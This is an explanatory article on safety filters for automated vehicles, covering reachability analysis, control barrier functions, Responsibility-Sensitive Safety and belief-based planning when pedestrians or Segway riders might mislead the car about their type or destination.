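# Safety filters for automated vehicles when other road users may deceive them

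## Safety filters and road users whose intentions are unknown

A safety filter runs in an automated vehicle while it drives, monitoring the actions the vehicle plans to take and replacing those that could lead to a crash or another safety failure. Engineers want these filters because learned software now does much of the ordinary driving, and nobody can prove in advance that it will always behave safely. A filter can provide part of that proof, but only under some assumption about what other road users will do, and researchers disagree about what that assumption should be. Other road users have goals the vehicle cannot observe, and a few of them may move in ways that mislead it.

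The running example is a car driving along a road while a person crosses it. The person may be on foot or on a Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle ridden standing up, and the car has to act before it is certain which. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scene as a computer simulation, and *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) uses it again. In this scene, a pedestrian can move across the road at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, while a Segway rider can reach 8 m/s but only in one direction. Both can also move along the road at up to 0.75 m/s either way.

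The Segway example stands in for facts that no camera shows, although a decent camera would often show whether somebody is standing on a Segway. Hu's version of the scene also includes a fact that no camera shows, the person's destination, which may be any of nine along the edges of the road.

### What the filter does

The task policy is the ordinary driving controller, designed to follow the route and arrive quickly. At each moment it proposes an action, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. The safety filter uses a monitor to check the proposed action, then either allows it or overrides it using a fallback policy designed only to keep the vehicle safe. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) showed that many apparently different methods share this structure.

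Separating the filter from the task policy lets engineers design the filter without any knowledge of the trip, and design the task policy as if crashes were impossible. Hsu and colleagues prove that an ideal filter overrides only actions that would immediately take the vehicle into a state where safety can no longer be guaranteed. They add that nobody can compute this ideal filter for most robots of practical interest, so real filters fall short of it.

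Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a related arrangement, in which a separate onboard layer verifies the trajectories its learned driving model generates, but gives no details of the check. According to *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026), the road-vehicle standard ISO/PAS 8800 requires supervisory logic that keeps AI components within predefined limits.

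### Not having crashed is different from being safe

The failure set contains the situations the vehicle must avoid, which in the crossing scene are colliding with the person and leaving the road. Hu describes the set with a margin, a number that measures how far the current situation is from failure and turns negative once failure has occurred.

A car that is currently outside the failure set can still be unsafe, as an example from Hess and colleagues shows. The car is heading for a fixed obstacle 8 metres away and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice the braking rate. At 6 m/s, it needs 36/10, or 3.6 metres, so it can stop with 4.4 metres to spare. At 10 m/s, it needs 10 metres, so no action available to it will prevent the collision, even though it has not hit anything yet.

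The safe set contains only the situations from which the vehicle can avoid failure indefinitely. A situation's safety value is the largest margin that the vehicle can guarantee never to fall below, and the situation is in the safe set if this value is zero or more. For the braking car, if the margin is the distance to the obstacle, the safety value is the distance left after full braking. This is 4.4 in the first case and -2 in the second.

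A person is harder to handle than an obstacle because the future margin depends on that person's choices. The usual approach is to treat the encounter as a contest. At every step, the car picks its best action and the opponent (the other road user in the calculation, hostile or not) picks the most damaging action it is allowed. The Isaacs equation, which the next section explains, gives the value of this contest. The safe set contains the situations from which the car can avoid failure against every opponent action the filter allows for, so changing the list of allowed actions changes the safe set.

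With a safety value in hand, the simplest kind of filter, a switching filter, follows a short rule:

- If the planned action keeps the next safety value at or above a threshold, whatever the opponent does within the allowed list, carry out the planned action.
- Otherwise carry out the fallback action.

If the safety value is exact, the threshold can be zero. Hu's value comes from a neural network that only approximates the true one, and a threshold above zero leaves room for its errors but makes the safe set smaller. Suppose the task policy in the braking-car example never brakes. A filter with a threshold of zero lets the car roll for 4.4 metres and then brakes as hard as the car can. With a threshold of one metre, the braking starts one metre sooner. Hess and colleagues also show a smoother filter that starts to brake earlier and more gently, which avoids jolting the passengers. This filter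 still needs a safe set, so the same question about the opponent applies.

### Why the car cannot simply stop

A filter can be perfectly safe but useless. Hsu and colleagues observe that a robot can avoid every collision with fixed obstacles by never moving, but that customers may then return it. They also mention prototype automated cars that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

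A similar problem occurs in the crossing scene. In one simulated run by Hu and colleagues, the car guarded at all times against everything either kind of person could do. The person moved to the middle of the road, the car's policy found no safe way past, and the car stopped and stayed there until the ten-second trial ended. Roboticists call this the "freezing robot" problem.

A safety filter's permissiveness is how much it lets the task policy do. Researchers measure it by the size of the safe set, by how often the vehicle completes its task, or by how often the system rejects situations because it cannot verify that they are safe. These measures are related, since a filter with a larger safe set intervenes less often, but a filter can do well on one and poorly on another.

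The space a car must leave depends on what it assumes about its opponent. Suppose the car needs two seconds to get past. In that time a pedestrian can move up to 4 metres to either side, covering a strip 8 metres wide. A Segway rider can end up as much as 16 metres away on one side. A car that must allow for both has to avoid a strip 20 metres wide, which is wider than an ordinary four-lane road. This rough estimate overstates the problem because it ignores the car's ability to react during those two seconds, but a car that could rule out the Segway would still have far more room.

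### Types and beliefs

In game theory, a hidden fact about an agent that limits or explains its actions is called the agent's type. Examples are whether the person is on foot or on a Segway, an agent's destination, and a driver's willingness to give way. For each type, the filter considers a set of actions possible, such as the velocity ranges above.

The car's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible types. It starts from some initial belief, the prior, and revises it as it watches the person move. Bayes' rule gives the revision:

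new belief in a type ∝ old belief in that type × probability of the observed movement if the person is of that type

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to one. To use the rule, the car needs a model of how each type tends to move. Hu uses a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the middle of each type's range. In the crossing direction, the pedestrian's curve is centred at 0 m/s and the Segway's at -4 m/s.

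Suppose the car begins undecided, with probability 0.5 on each type, and sees the person standing still, at 0 m/s. The answer depends on how wide the bell curves are. Take a standard deviation of 2 m/s, a value chosen here purely for illustration. The observation sits at the centre of the pedestrian's curve, so give it a relative likelihood of 1. It lies 4 m/s, or two standard deviations, from the centre of the Segway's curve, where the likelihood is exp(-4²/(2 × 2²)) = exp(-2), about 0.135. The equal priors cancel, and the new belief in "pedestrian" is

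1 / (1 + 0.135) ≈ 0.88.

A second observation of 0 m/s would raise it to about 0.98.

The car may be reaching a belief of 0.88 too quickly, since that figure depends as much on the car's model as on the person. The car has only seen somebody stand still, which a Segway rider can do as easily as a pedestrian because 0 lies within both ranges. It is confident because its model assumes that riders are usually moving. The belief also depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. The same observation gives only 0.62 with a standard deviation of 4 m/s, and more than 0.999 with 1 m/s.

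### Deception and exploitation

The same model shows how a person could keep the car uncertain about their type. An observed velocity of -2 m/s lies exactly halfway between the two centres, so it is equally likely under both types, and the belief stays at 0.5 however long the person maintains that velocity. Pedestrians and Segway riders can both move at that speed.

Deception here means movement chosen to keep the vehicle's belief wrong or undecided. Work on robot motion distinguishes two kinds, which *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), drawing on Masters and Sardina, calls "showing the false" and "hiding the true". A rider who stands still until the car takes them for a pedestrian is showing the false, while the person who walks at -2 m/s is hiding the true. For an agent with a secret destination, *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*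 (2025) calls the two kinds exaggeration, which means heading for a decoy goal, and ambiguity, which means staying noncommittal for as long as possible before turning towards the real goal.

In the simulations, a second control policy generates the person's movements. The researchers trained it by trial and error to make the car fail. In one run by Hu and colleagues, it switched back and forth between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements as the car approached. Hu's later version produced movements that kept the car's belief close to evenly split. These runs show that such movement is possible within the rules of the simulation, but they provide no evidence about whether real people move this way.

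Exploitation means taking advantage of a vehicle's known caution and, unlike deception, doesn't depend on hiding anything. A pedestrian may step out in front of an automated car because such cars always stop, and the car may predict this correctly and still lose its right of way. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) offers two explanations for why drivers leave smaller gaps when they change lanes in front of Waymo's cars than in front of human drivers. Some drivers may deliberately take advantage of the car's unwillingness to contest the gap. Others may have adjusted without noticing, because smooth and reliable braking makes a short gap feel less risky. Under either explanation, drivers aren't hiding their intentions.

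Deception by movement also differs from using appearance to fool the car's sensors. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) dressed simulated pedestrians in patterned shirts that a car's vision software misclassified as a stop sign.

Designing a filter involves a tradeoff between resisting deception and resisting exploitation. A filter that always guards against both the pedestrian and the Segway does not use the car's belief about the person's type, so misleading the car about it gains nothing. But the filter's caution is predictable, and anyone can exploit it to make the car yield. A filter that relaxes when the car believes the person is a pedestrian is harder to exploit in this way, but a Segway rider who can influence that belief may benefit from misleading the car.

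### Which actions should the filter guard against?

In the earlier example, the car's belief in "Segway" fell to 0.12 after the person stood still for one observation. Should the filter still prepare for a sudden move at 8 m/s?

A cautious filter guards against every possible type of road user, whether that type's probability is 0.12 or any other value. Most safety methods for robots among other agents assume the worst in this way, and Hsu and colleagues connect that assumption with freezing. A planner that acts only on the most likely type drives as if the person were certainly on foot. Hu and colleagues take a middle position, in which the filter may ignore a type while its probability is below a chosen threshold, provided the safety calculation also covers how the belief could change later.

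Safety alone will not decide between them. Hsu and colleagues answer critics who take a filter's guarantees for promises of absolute safety by pointing out that every guarantee holds under stated conditions. The list of opponent actions is one of those conditions. If the list leaves out the Segway, the guarantee covers only pedestrians, not a rider who stood still for a moment and then set off. If the list always includes the Segway, the car may wait for a rider who was never there. The dispute is over which opponent actions belong on the list, and whether the car's own belief should affect that choice.

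## Fixing in advance what other road users may do

The simplest way to stop a road user from misleading the filter is to keep the car's belief out of the safety calculation. Engineers decide before the trip which actions by the other road user the filter will guard against. This set of actions, called the control bound, stays the same however that person moves.

Supporters of a fixed bound disagree about which moves it should cover. Some would include every physically possible move, while others would include only those a reasonable driver would expect, because they think nobody could drive at all if they had to guard against every possible move.

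### Every physically possible move

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method for computing the safe set when the opponent may do its worst. When the car and the opponent act at regular time steps, the safety value solves the discrete Isaacs equation, which Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, write in this form:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of [ min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) ] }

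- x is the current situation, meaning everyone's position, speed and heading.
- g(x) is the margin now.
- u is the car's action.
- d is the opponent's action, which can be anything in the control bound. (Oh and colleagues also use d for outside forces and errors in the vehicle model.)
- f(x, u, d) is the situation one time step later.
- V is the safety value.

The equation is easiest to read from the inside out. Suppose the margin is now 3 metres, the car can brake or drive on, and a person at the roadside can wait or step forward. These are invented safety values for the four situations that could follow:

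| Car's action | Person waits | Person steps forward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | 3 | 1 |
| Drive on | 4 | -2 |

The inner minimum is the worst case for each action, which is 1 for braking and -2 for driving on. The maximum of these is 1. The outer minimum is the smaller of this and the present margin of 3, so the value is 1. The situation is therefore in the safe set, and a switching filter would block the plan to drive on.

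Removing "steps forward" from the control bound changes the worst cases to 3 and 4 and raises the safety value to 3, so the filter lets the car drive on. If the person steps forward anyway, the car ends up in a situation worth -2, from which it can no longer guarantee safety.

V appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer solves it by repetition. It first sets V equal to the present margin in every situation, then works out the right-hand side for each one and uses the results as the new V. Each round accounts for one more time step, and once the values stop changing, V covers the whole future.

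The situations with a value of zero or more form the largest safe set for that control bound. From any of them, the car has an action that keeps the next value at zero or above against every allowed reply, and it can repeat this at every later step. Because the value V is never larger than the margin g, the margin never turns negative. From a situation with a negative value, the opponent can force the margin below zero whatever the car does, so no filter could guarantee safety.

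Because the minimum is inside the maximum, the opponent picks its action after seeing the car's. A guarantee that holds against the most damaging reply the bound allows also holds against a road user who is hiding an intention. This requires that the road user's real actions stay within the bound, that the car measures positions and speeds correctly, and that the exact V is known, which is hard to obtain.

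Even an exact solution can fail because of timing. Most available solvers treat time as continuous and assume that the filter can step in the instant the car reaches the edge of the safe set. Real controllers update at intervals, and a car moving at 20 m/s with an update every 0.1 seconds covers 2 metres between updates. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) shows a simulated robot leaving the safe set between two updates and hitting an obstacle it could have avoided.

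Engineers usually deal with this by adding a hand-tuned margin. Borquez instead computes the margin by finding every situation from which the robot could leave the safe set within one update if its own controller and the outside disturbance both pushed it toward the boundary. The filter intervenes when the robot reaches one of these situations.

### Replacing the grid with a learned opponent

A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention than a switching filter. It is a function h that is negative everywhere in the failure set, and the filter limits how quickly h may fall. If h is now 10 and must keep at least 80% of its value at each step, the next value must be at least 8, whichever allowed action the opponent takes. The filter picks the action that meets this condition and is closest to what the task policy proposed.

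This works only if the car always has an action that meets the condition, and it is difficult to find an h that ensures this. Existing methods mostly need an explicit model of the vehicle and often certify only part of the largest safe set. Oh and colleagues prove that the safety value V can serve as h, which allows gradual intervention over that whole set.

Computing V is the main obstacle. The traditional method stores a value at every point of a grid. Borquez's robot needs three coordinates, two for position and one for heading, and its grid has 101 × 281 × 181 points, or about 5.1 million. Each additional coordinate multiplies the total. The crossing scene has seven physical coordinates, five for the car and two for the person. A coarse grid with 30 points per coordinate would have about 22 billion points, and adding a second pedestrian would raise that to about 20 trillion. Hu puts the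 practical limit at seven dimensions.

One way round the limit is to solve a smaller problem and reuse the answer. *DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) computes V for a single pair of vehicles, using their relative positions, and looks it up for each nearby vehicle in turn. But an action that is safe with respect to one neighbour may be unsafe with respect to another. To make sure that the filter always returns an action, *DualShield* lets it violate the safety condition at a high penalty, so the formal guarantee lapses in the most extreme situations.

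Adversarial reinforcement learning does not use the grid. A simulator runs the encounter many times while two neural networks learn by trial and error, one choosing the car's actions and the other the opponent's. A third network, the critic, estimates the safety value. Training adjusts the critic until its estimates roughly satisfy the Isaacs equation in the situations that came up in simulation. The car's network learns to raise the critic's estimate, and the opponent's network learns to lower it.

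Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac published a method of this kind, ISAACS, in 2023. A successor, MAGICS, makes the opponent's network learn faster than the car's, so that the opponent stays close to its best reply. According to Oh and colleagues, this training provably settles at a local equilibrium, where neither side can gain by slightly changing its own policy. Gameplay filters add a check while the vehicle is running, by simulating the coming encounter faster than real time.

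Oh and colleagues' contribution is to combine this training with a barrier function. An opponent trained against only one finished controller may respond badly to actions that controller would never take, so they trained another opponent against saved controllers from several training runs.

In tests on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state dimensions, the learned opponent pushed the robot with forces of up to 50 newtons. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe 16% of the time with no filter, 38% with a switching filter and 100% with the barrier-function filter. The switching filter did badly because it acts at the last moment, when a small error in the learned value is enough to cause a fall. A walking robot differs greatly from a car in traffic, but any switching filter that relies on a learned value would have the same weakness.

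Learning the filter with a neural network weakens its guarantee. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems about the exact solution don't carry over directly to the network, and their proof for the learned filter covers only opponents close to the one they trained. A road user who behaves quite differently, while staying inside the control bound, could still cause a failure. Road users gain nothing against such a filter by lying about their type, but they can exploit situations where the network's estimate is wrong.

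Guarding against everything also takes up more space. Over three seconds, the filter must allow for the 24 metres that a Segway rider could cover, not just a pedestrian's 6, even if the person has been walking for a while, because the bound is fixed and doesn't shrink with new observations. In Hu's simulations, a car with a learned filter of this kind completed its trip in only 37.6% of trials and stayed safe in 77.7%.

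### Every reasonable move

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, argued in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that no car can be safe against every physically possible move by others. Their example is a car surrounded by others on a busy highway. It cannot stop one of them from swerving into it, and could avoid such positions only by "staying in the parking lot". If the bound on other cars' moves includes every possible swerve, the Isaacs equation gives ordinary highway traffic a negative safety value.

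*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) agrees that avoiding all such situations is neither meaningful nor possible. It also describes work by Althoff and colleagues, who calculate where other vehicles could go but exclude behaviour for which only the other driver would be to blame.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took their replacement from the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five rules into mathematics:

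- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

The rule against hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum following distance. Suppose the car in front brakes as hard as the model assumes it can, at a_lead. From speed v_front, it travels v_front² / (2 a_lead) before it stops.

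The car behind needs a response time ρ before it starts to brake. In the worst case it is speeding up during that time, at a rate a_acc. It covers v_rear ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² and reaches a speed of v_rear + a_acc ρ. It then brakes at a_own or harder, and needs at most (v_rear + a_acc ρ)² / (2 a_own) to stop. The gap must be at least as large as the difference between the distances the two cars travel:

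d = v_rear ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_rear + a_acc ρ)² / (2 a_own) − v_front² / (2 a_lead)

If this is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Checking the gap after both cars have stopped is enough, because a car that brakes no harder than the one in front keeps getting closer to it until then.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The car behind has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². It then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and it assumes that the car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s². During the response time, the car behind can cover 10.4 metres and reach 21.5 m/s. Braking then takes up to 57.8 metres. The car in front, braking at 8 m/s², stops in 25 metres, so the gap must be at least about 43 metres.

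The result depends heavily on the assumed braking rates:

| Assumed braking of the car in front | Gap if own braking is at least 4 m/s² | Gap if own braking is at least 8 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 8 m/s² | 43 m | 14 m |
| Up to 10 m/s² | 48 m | 19 m |
| No limit | 68 m | 39 m |

The bottom row assumes that the car in front could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that normal traffic could not flow if cars had to allow for this. Assuming a lower limit on braking permits closer following but will be wrong more often. They think regulators should choose the values, since these determine what drivers may assume about each other.

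A car that is too close must respond properly by braking at a_own or harder, after the response time, until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always does this never hits the car in front, provided that car brakes no harder than assumed and does not reverse. On a road with many cars, the automated car works out its response to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions so that these responses never conflict, which avoids the problem that Yang and colleagues had to work around with a penalty.

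*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove the safety and optimality of the part of RSS that deals with motion along the road. In *Vision Zero* (2019), Mobileye adapted RSS to help human drivers brake. The paper states that its guarantee requires all road users to comply.

### From one company's model to a standard

In April 2022, the engineering body IEEE turned the general idea into a standard, IEEE 2846, which lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must at least consider. In a presentation three months earlier, IEEE (2022) defined "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For a pedestrian crossing the road, the listed assumptions are limits on speed, response time and how quickly the person changes direction.

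IEEE names these limits without setting their values, and measurements don't determine them either. The presentation gives examples from a review of published research. In one laboratory study, the highest speeds were 1.8 m/s for walking and 4 m/s for jogging. For people crossing against the rules, one source gives a maximum of 4.6 m/s and others give 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of the fastest sprinters. In three seconds, a person would cover 5.4 metres at the lowest of these speeds and 37 metres at the highest. A developer who assumes the highest speed gets a filter at least as cautious as one that guards against the Segway, because the Segway's 8 m/s is within the range for people on foot.

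Regulators had set very few values by then, and IEEE found only two examples, both in rules for automated lane keeping. A German rule allowed a car to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². A United Nations regulation classed braking above 5 m/s² by the automated car as an emergency manoeuvre.

The standard is still in force, and IEEE (2026) reports that an amendment covering further scenarios and kinds of road user came out in May 2026. The working group's eight voting members are Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. A companion guide from April 2025 helps developers choose values and, according to IEEE's working group page (*WG*), update their assumptions as an encounter unfolds. That would allow a bound that changes during the encounter. According to the same page, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and following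 it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

### Misleading a car that follows fixed rules

RSS works well against a road user who misleads the car but stays within the assumed limits. If a driver signals for an exit, drifts towards it, then stays in the lane and brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind can still stop in time because it has kept a 43-metre gap regardless of what the driver seemed to intend. When the car cannot tell which route another vehicle will take, as at a junction, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require it to respond properly for every possible route.

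A driver who exceeds the model's limits can cause a crash. Suppose the car behind is set to brake at 8 m/s² and follows at the permitted 14 metres, but the driver in front brakes at 10 m/s² when the model allowed for only 8. In the worst case, the gap is 5 metres too short and the car behind hits the one in front at about 9 m/s (32 km/h). If it had been set to brake at only 4 m/s², it would have followed at 43 metres and had room to spare, because it could brake harder than that.

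Pedestrians can do more harm by breaking the rules, because RSS lets the car rely on its right of way. In one of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' examples, a person stands at a crossing, facing a red light, while a car approaches on green. The car may assume that the person will stay on the pavement, so it may drive at normal speed. If the person steps out while the car can still stop, it must brake. If they step out too late for it to stop, the car could hit them, and under RSS it isn't responsible. Somebody who pretends to wait and then steps out can therefore cause a collision without the car breaking any rule. RSS guarantees that the car won't cause a crash, but other road users still can.

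For such cases, RSS also requires a car that sees another road user behaving improperly to take evasive action if it can do so without endangering anyone else. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* page gives the example of veering into the next lane when an object suddenly appears, even if that breaks the rules about lane markings. But the car plans its evasive action by predicting that the other road user will keep accelerating or braking as it is now, and that one who is braking will stop and stay stopped. A person who keeps changing speed, roughly as the opponent did in one of Hu and colleagues' simulations, can make this prediction wrong.

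How the car classifies a road user also matters, because RSS sets different limits for pedestrians and vehicles. For a person standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². The person could then move 50 centimetres before stopping, so the car only needs to be able to stay outside a circle of that radius around them. In Hu's model, a Segway rider can reach 8 m/s instantly and so cover 4 metres in the first half-second. A fixed limit for each class protects against errors in predicting intentions only if the car has identified the class correctly.

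Fixed rules do not discourage exploitation. A gap of 43 metres at 72 km/h leaves plenty of room for other drivers to cut in, and each time they do, the automated car must drop back to restore the gap.

### The charge of over-caution

The most common complaint about fixed bounds is that they cause the "freezing robot" problem, in which the car stops because no other action looks safe. This happens once the region that a person might reach covers the full width of the road. Waiting doesn't help, because the bound stays the same however much the car has seen. Hu criticizes such filters for treating the car's uncertainty as permanent, when a few seconds of watching would often reduce it.

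Defenders of the strict version can reply that the Isaacs equation lets the car choose a new action at every step. Yang and colleagues point out that this gives tighter results than fixing everyone's behaviour in advance.

Poor approximation also causes some of the caution. Oh and colleagues tested their barrier function on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 60 degrees of upright. The learned function recovered nearly all of the largest safe set, while two simpler hand-written formulas covered much less. With the same control bound, all three filters kept the pendulum safe in every one of 20 runs against their worst-case disturbances, so the larger safe set did not reduce safety in that test.

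A better planner can also reduce the number of interventions. Yang and colleagues feed V into the software that plans the car's route, which then avoids situations where the filter would have to intervene. In simulated U-turns across traffic, this planner was safer and more efficient than other leading planners.

RSS addresses the complaint with a smaller bound. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made usefulness one of their design goals, alongside agreement with how people understand the law. For example, they reject a rule that would let a car change lanes only into a gap so large that nobody else has to adjust. The rule would be safe, but a car following it would block traffic in most countries.

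Recent work lets the bound vary with conditions the car can measure. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) trained a single filter that takes the shape of the road, the tyres' grip and the assumed strength of outside disturbances as inputs. The filter restricts the car more on slippery roads than on dry ones.

Sahin and colleagues simulated the filter on 11 tracks not used in training, and it kept the car within the boundaries at every grip level tested. Compared with filters trained for each track, its intervention rate differed by at most 1.2 percentage points and the car's speed by at most 0.09 m/s. They then tested the filter in a full-size car, with a professional driver trying to approach the boundary and an automated racing controller driving laps near the limit of the tyres' grip. The car stayed within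 the boundaries in every session. They describe the learned safe set as uncertified. The filter also needs the correct grip value, because a safe set computed for too much grip includes situations from which the car cannot recover.

These tests involved staying on a track with no other road users. They show that a filter can adapt to its surroundings without guessing anyone's intentions, and nobody can change a road's grip by moving deceptively. The same approach could adapt to whether a person is walking or riding a Segway when a camera shows this clearly. It could not adapt to where the person is going, because the only evidence for that is how the person moves, which the person controls.

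## Acting on the intention that seems most likely

A filter with a fixed bound does not use people's movements to predict where they are going, but many researchers think the car should. Most people crossing a road have no reason to mislead a car, so their movements are usually a good guide to their intentions.

*Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) describes a pedestrian in the middle of the road who is probably walking to the right but has just glanced back to the left. The car must pass behind the pedestrian, on the side they are leaving. If its plan has to allow for both directions from start to finish, both sides of the road are blocked and the car brakes hard, even though watching for another second or two would probably show which way the pedestrian is going.

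A test on recorded traffic gives this view some support. Hu and colleagues simulated an intersection from a Waymo dataset, in which the other vehicle followed its recorded path. A planner that treated a neural network's forecasts as correct and replanned at every step got through safely. It also drove more like the original car than two more cautious policies did. The test covered a single scene, and the other driver was not trying to mislead anyone.

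Most of the methods below are planners, software that chooses the vehicle's path for the next few seconds, so they belong to the task policy. They matter here because the same inference about intentions can also be used to decide which actions a filter guards against.

### Planning for one type

The least cautious method picks the type with the highest probability and plans as if it were certain. The car updates its belief, computes the best path for that type, carries out the first action and starts again. In the earlier example, this planner would ignore the possibility of a Segway whether its belief in "pedestrian" was 0.88 or 0.51.

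If the person then does something unexpected, the car updates its belief and changes its plan once another type becomes the most probable. Until then, it does not prepare for the other type. Peters and colleagues point out that when two types are equally likely, committing to one puts the car on a collision course half the time.

In some of their simulations, the first observations happened to favour the wrong type, and a planner of this kind acted on that type alone and crashed. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often than those that weighed several types, each of which failed in fewer than 1% of runs. The simulated people were heading for fixed goals and not hiding anything.

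### Keeping several types in play

Contingency planning prepares for more than one type. In the version that Hu and colleagues used for comparison, the car drops every type whose probability is below a threshold and guards against the rest. With a threshold of 0.05, the car in the earlier example would still guard against the Segway after one observation, when its probability is 0.12, but not after two, when it is about 0.02.

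Such a planner depends heavily on its starting belief. In one simulation, the car began with a probability of 0.92 that the person would not cross the road and 0.01 for each of eight other destinations. All eight were below the threshold, so the car did not prepare for a crossing, and it later hit the person. Hu and colleagues describe the dropped destinations as permanently ruled out. A planner that kept updating the full belief could restore one, but perhaps too late to help.

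Another version, which Hardy and Campbell published for road vehicles in 2013, uses a plan with branches. As *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) explains, the plan starts with a shared segment that is safe whichever type the person turns out to be. At a chosen moment, the branching time, it splits into one continuation per type, and each continuation only has to be safe for that type. In the jaywalking example, the car might ease off the accelerator, then either pass on the left or brake and pass on the right. The plan is safe only if the car knows by the branching time which continuation to follow.

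Contingency games, which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2023, also allow for the way people react to the car. A pedestrian who sees the car slow down may cross sooner, for example. The car plans one path for each type, and a simulated person of each type chooses their own best path in reply. A solver looks for a set of paths from which neither side could do better by changing only its own. The car minimises its expected cost:

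sum over types θ of b(θ) × J(car's path for θ, person's path for θ)

Here b(θ) is the car's belief in type θ, and J is the penalty for the encounter, for example for hard braking or slow progress. Each of the car's paths must avoid a collision with a person of the type it is planned for, and all paths must use the same actions until the branching time.

To estimate the branching time, the planner predicts a path for each type and runs the belief update as if the car had already observed that path. It counts the steps until the belief is nearly certain, meaning that its entropy has fallen to 0.25, and uses the largest count. Entropy measures uncertainty and runs here from 0 for certainty to 1 for an even split. In the crossing scene, with the standard deviation of 2 m/s used earlier, one typical observation would raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.88 and lower the entropy from 1 to 0.53. A second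 would bring them to 0.98 and 0.13, so the plan would branch after two observations.

If the plan branches immediately, the car must pick one type to act on, as the least cautious planner does. If it never branches, the car guards against every type throughout. Peters and colleagues found that contingency games scored better on the planning objective than never branching, while keeping failures below 1%. A version that used hindsight to find the true moment of certainty did better still, so a more accurate estimate of the branching time would help.

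A single branching time fits poorly when several people reveal their intentions at different moments. In *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games*, Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) let the plan branch once for each person. They simulated a robot passing two people who crossed a road one behind the other. Over 100 runs, the success rate rose from 66% with one branching time to 94% with several.

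Average computing time fell from 1.72 to 0.46 seconds per planning step, but each step covered only 0.2 seconds of simulated time, so the planner was still too slow to replan at every step in real time. Most failures happened when the second person followed closely behind the first. Sometimes the robot stopped and found no way past, and sometimes it got too close when the solver did not settle on a consistent plan.

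### When the person fits no type

All these planners choose from a list of types, and a person may not match any of them. For example, somebody walking towards a door may swerve around spilt coffee that the robot has not noticed. In *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues start from the observation that no predictive model is perfect.

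Confidence-aware prediction, which Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, makes the forecast less certain when the person stops behaving as the model expects. It uses a common model of approximately rational behaviour:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × Q)

Q measures how well the action serves the person's presumed goal. β was traditionally called the rationality coefficient. When β is high, the person almost always takes the best action, and when it is zero, every action is equally likely. Fisac and colleagues instead treat β as the robot's confidence in its own model, since a person who seems irrational may have a good reason that the model leaves out.

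Suppose a person can step towards the door or away from it, and stepping towards it scores one point higher on Q. The model's probability of a step away is about 0.00005 when β is 10 and 0.49 when β is 0.05. If the robot initially assigns equal probability to these two values of β and then observes a step away, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the lower value above 0.999. The robot's forecast then spreads out in all directions, and the robot keeps further from the person.

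In practice, the robot tracks about ten values of β and gradually discounts old observations, so its confidence can recover. It uses the updated belief to map where the person might be at each future moment, and rejects any point on its path where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. The robot checks each moment separately, so it can underestimate the risk of the whole path. Fisac and colleagues rely on frequent replanning to compensate.

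The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. When people walked straight to a known goal, adjusting β made little difference. When they walked around a spill that the drone did not know about, the drone that adjusted β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than drones with β fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people headed for an unknown goal, the drone that adjusted β kept about the same distance as the others but arrived several seconds sooner.

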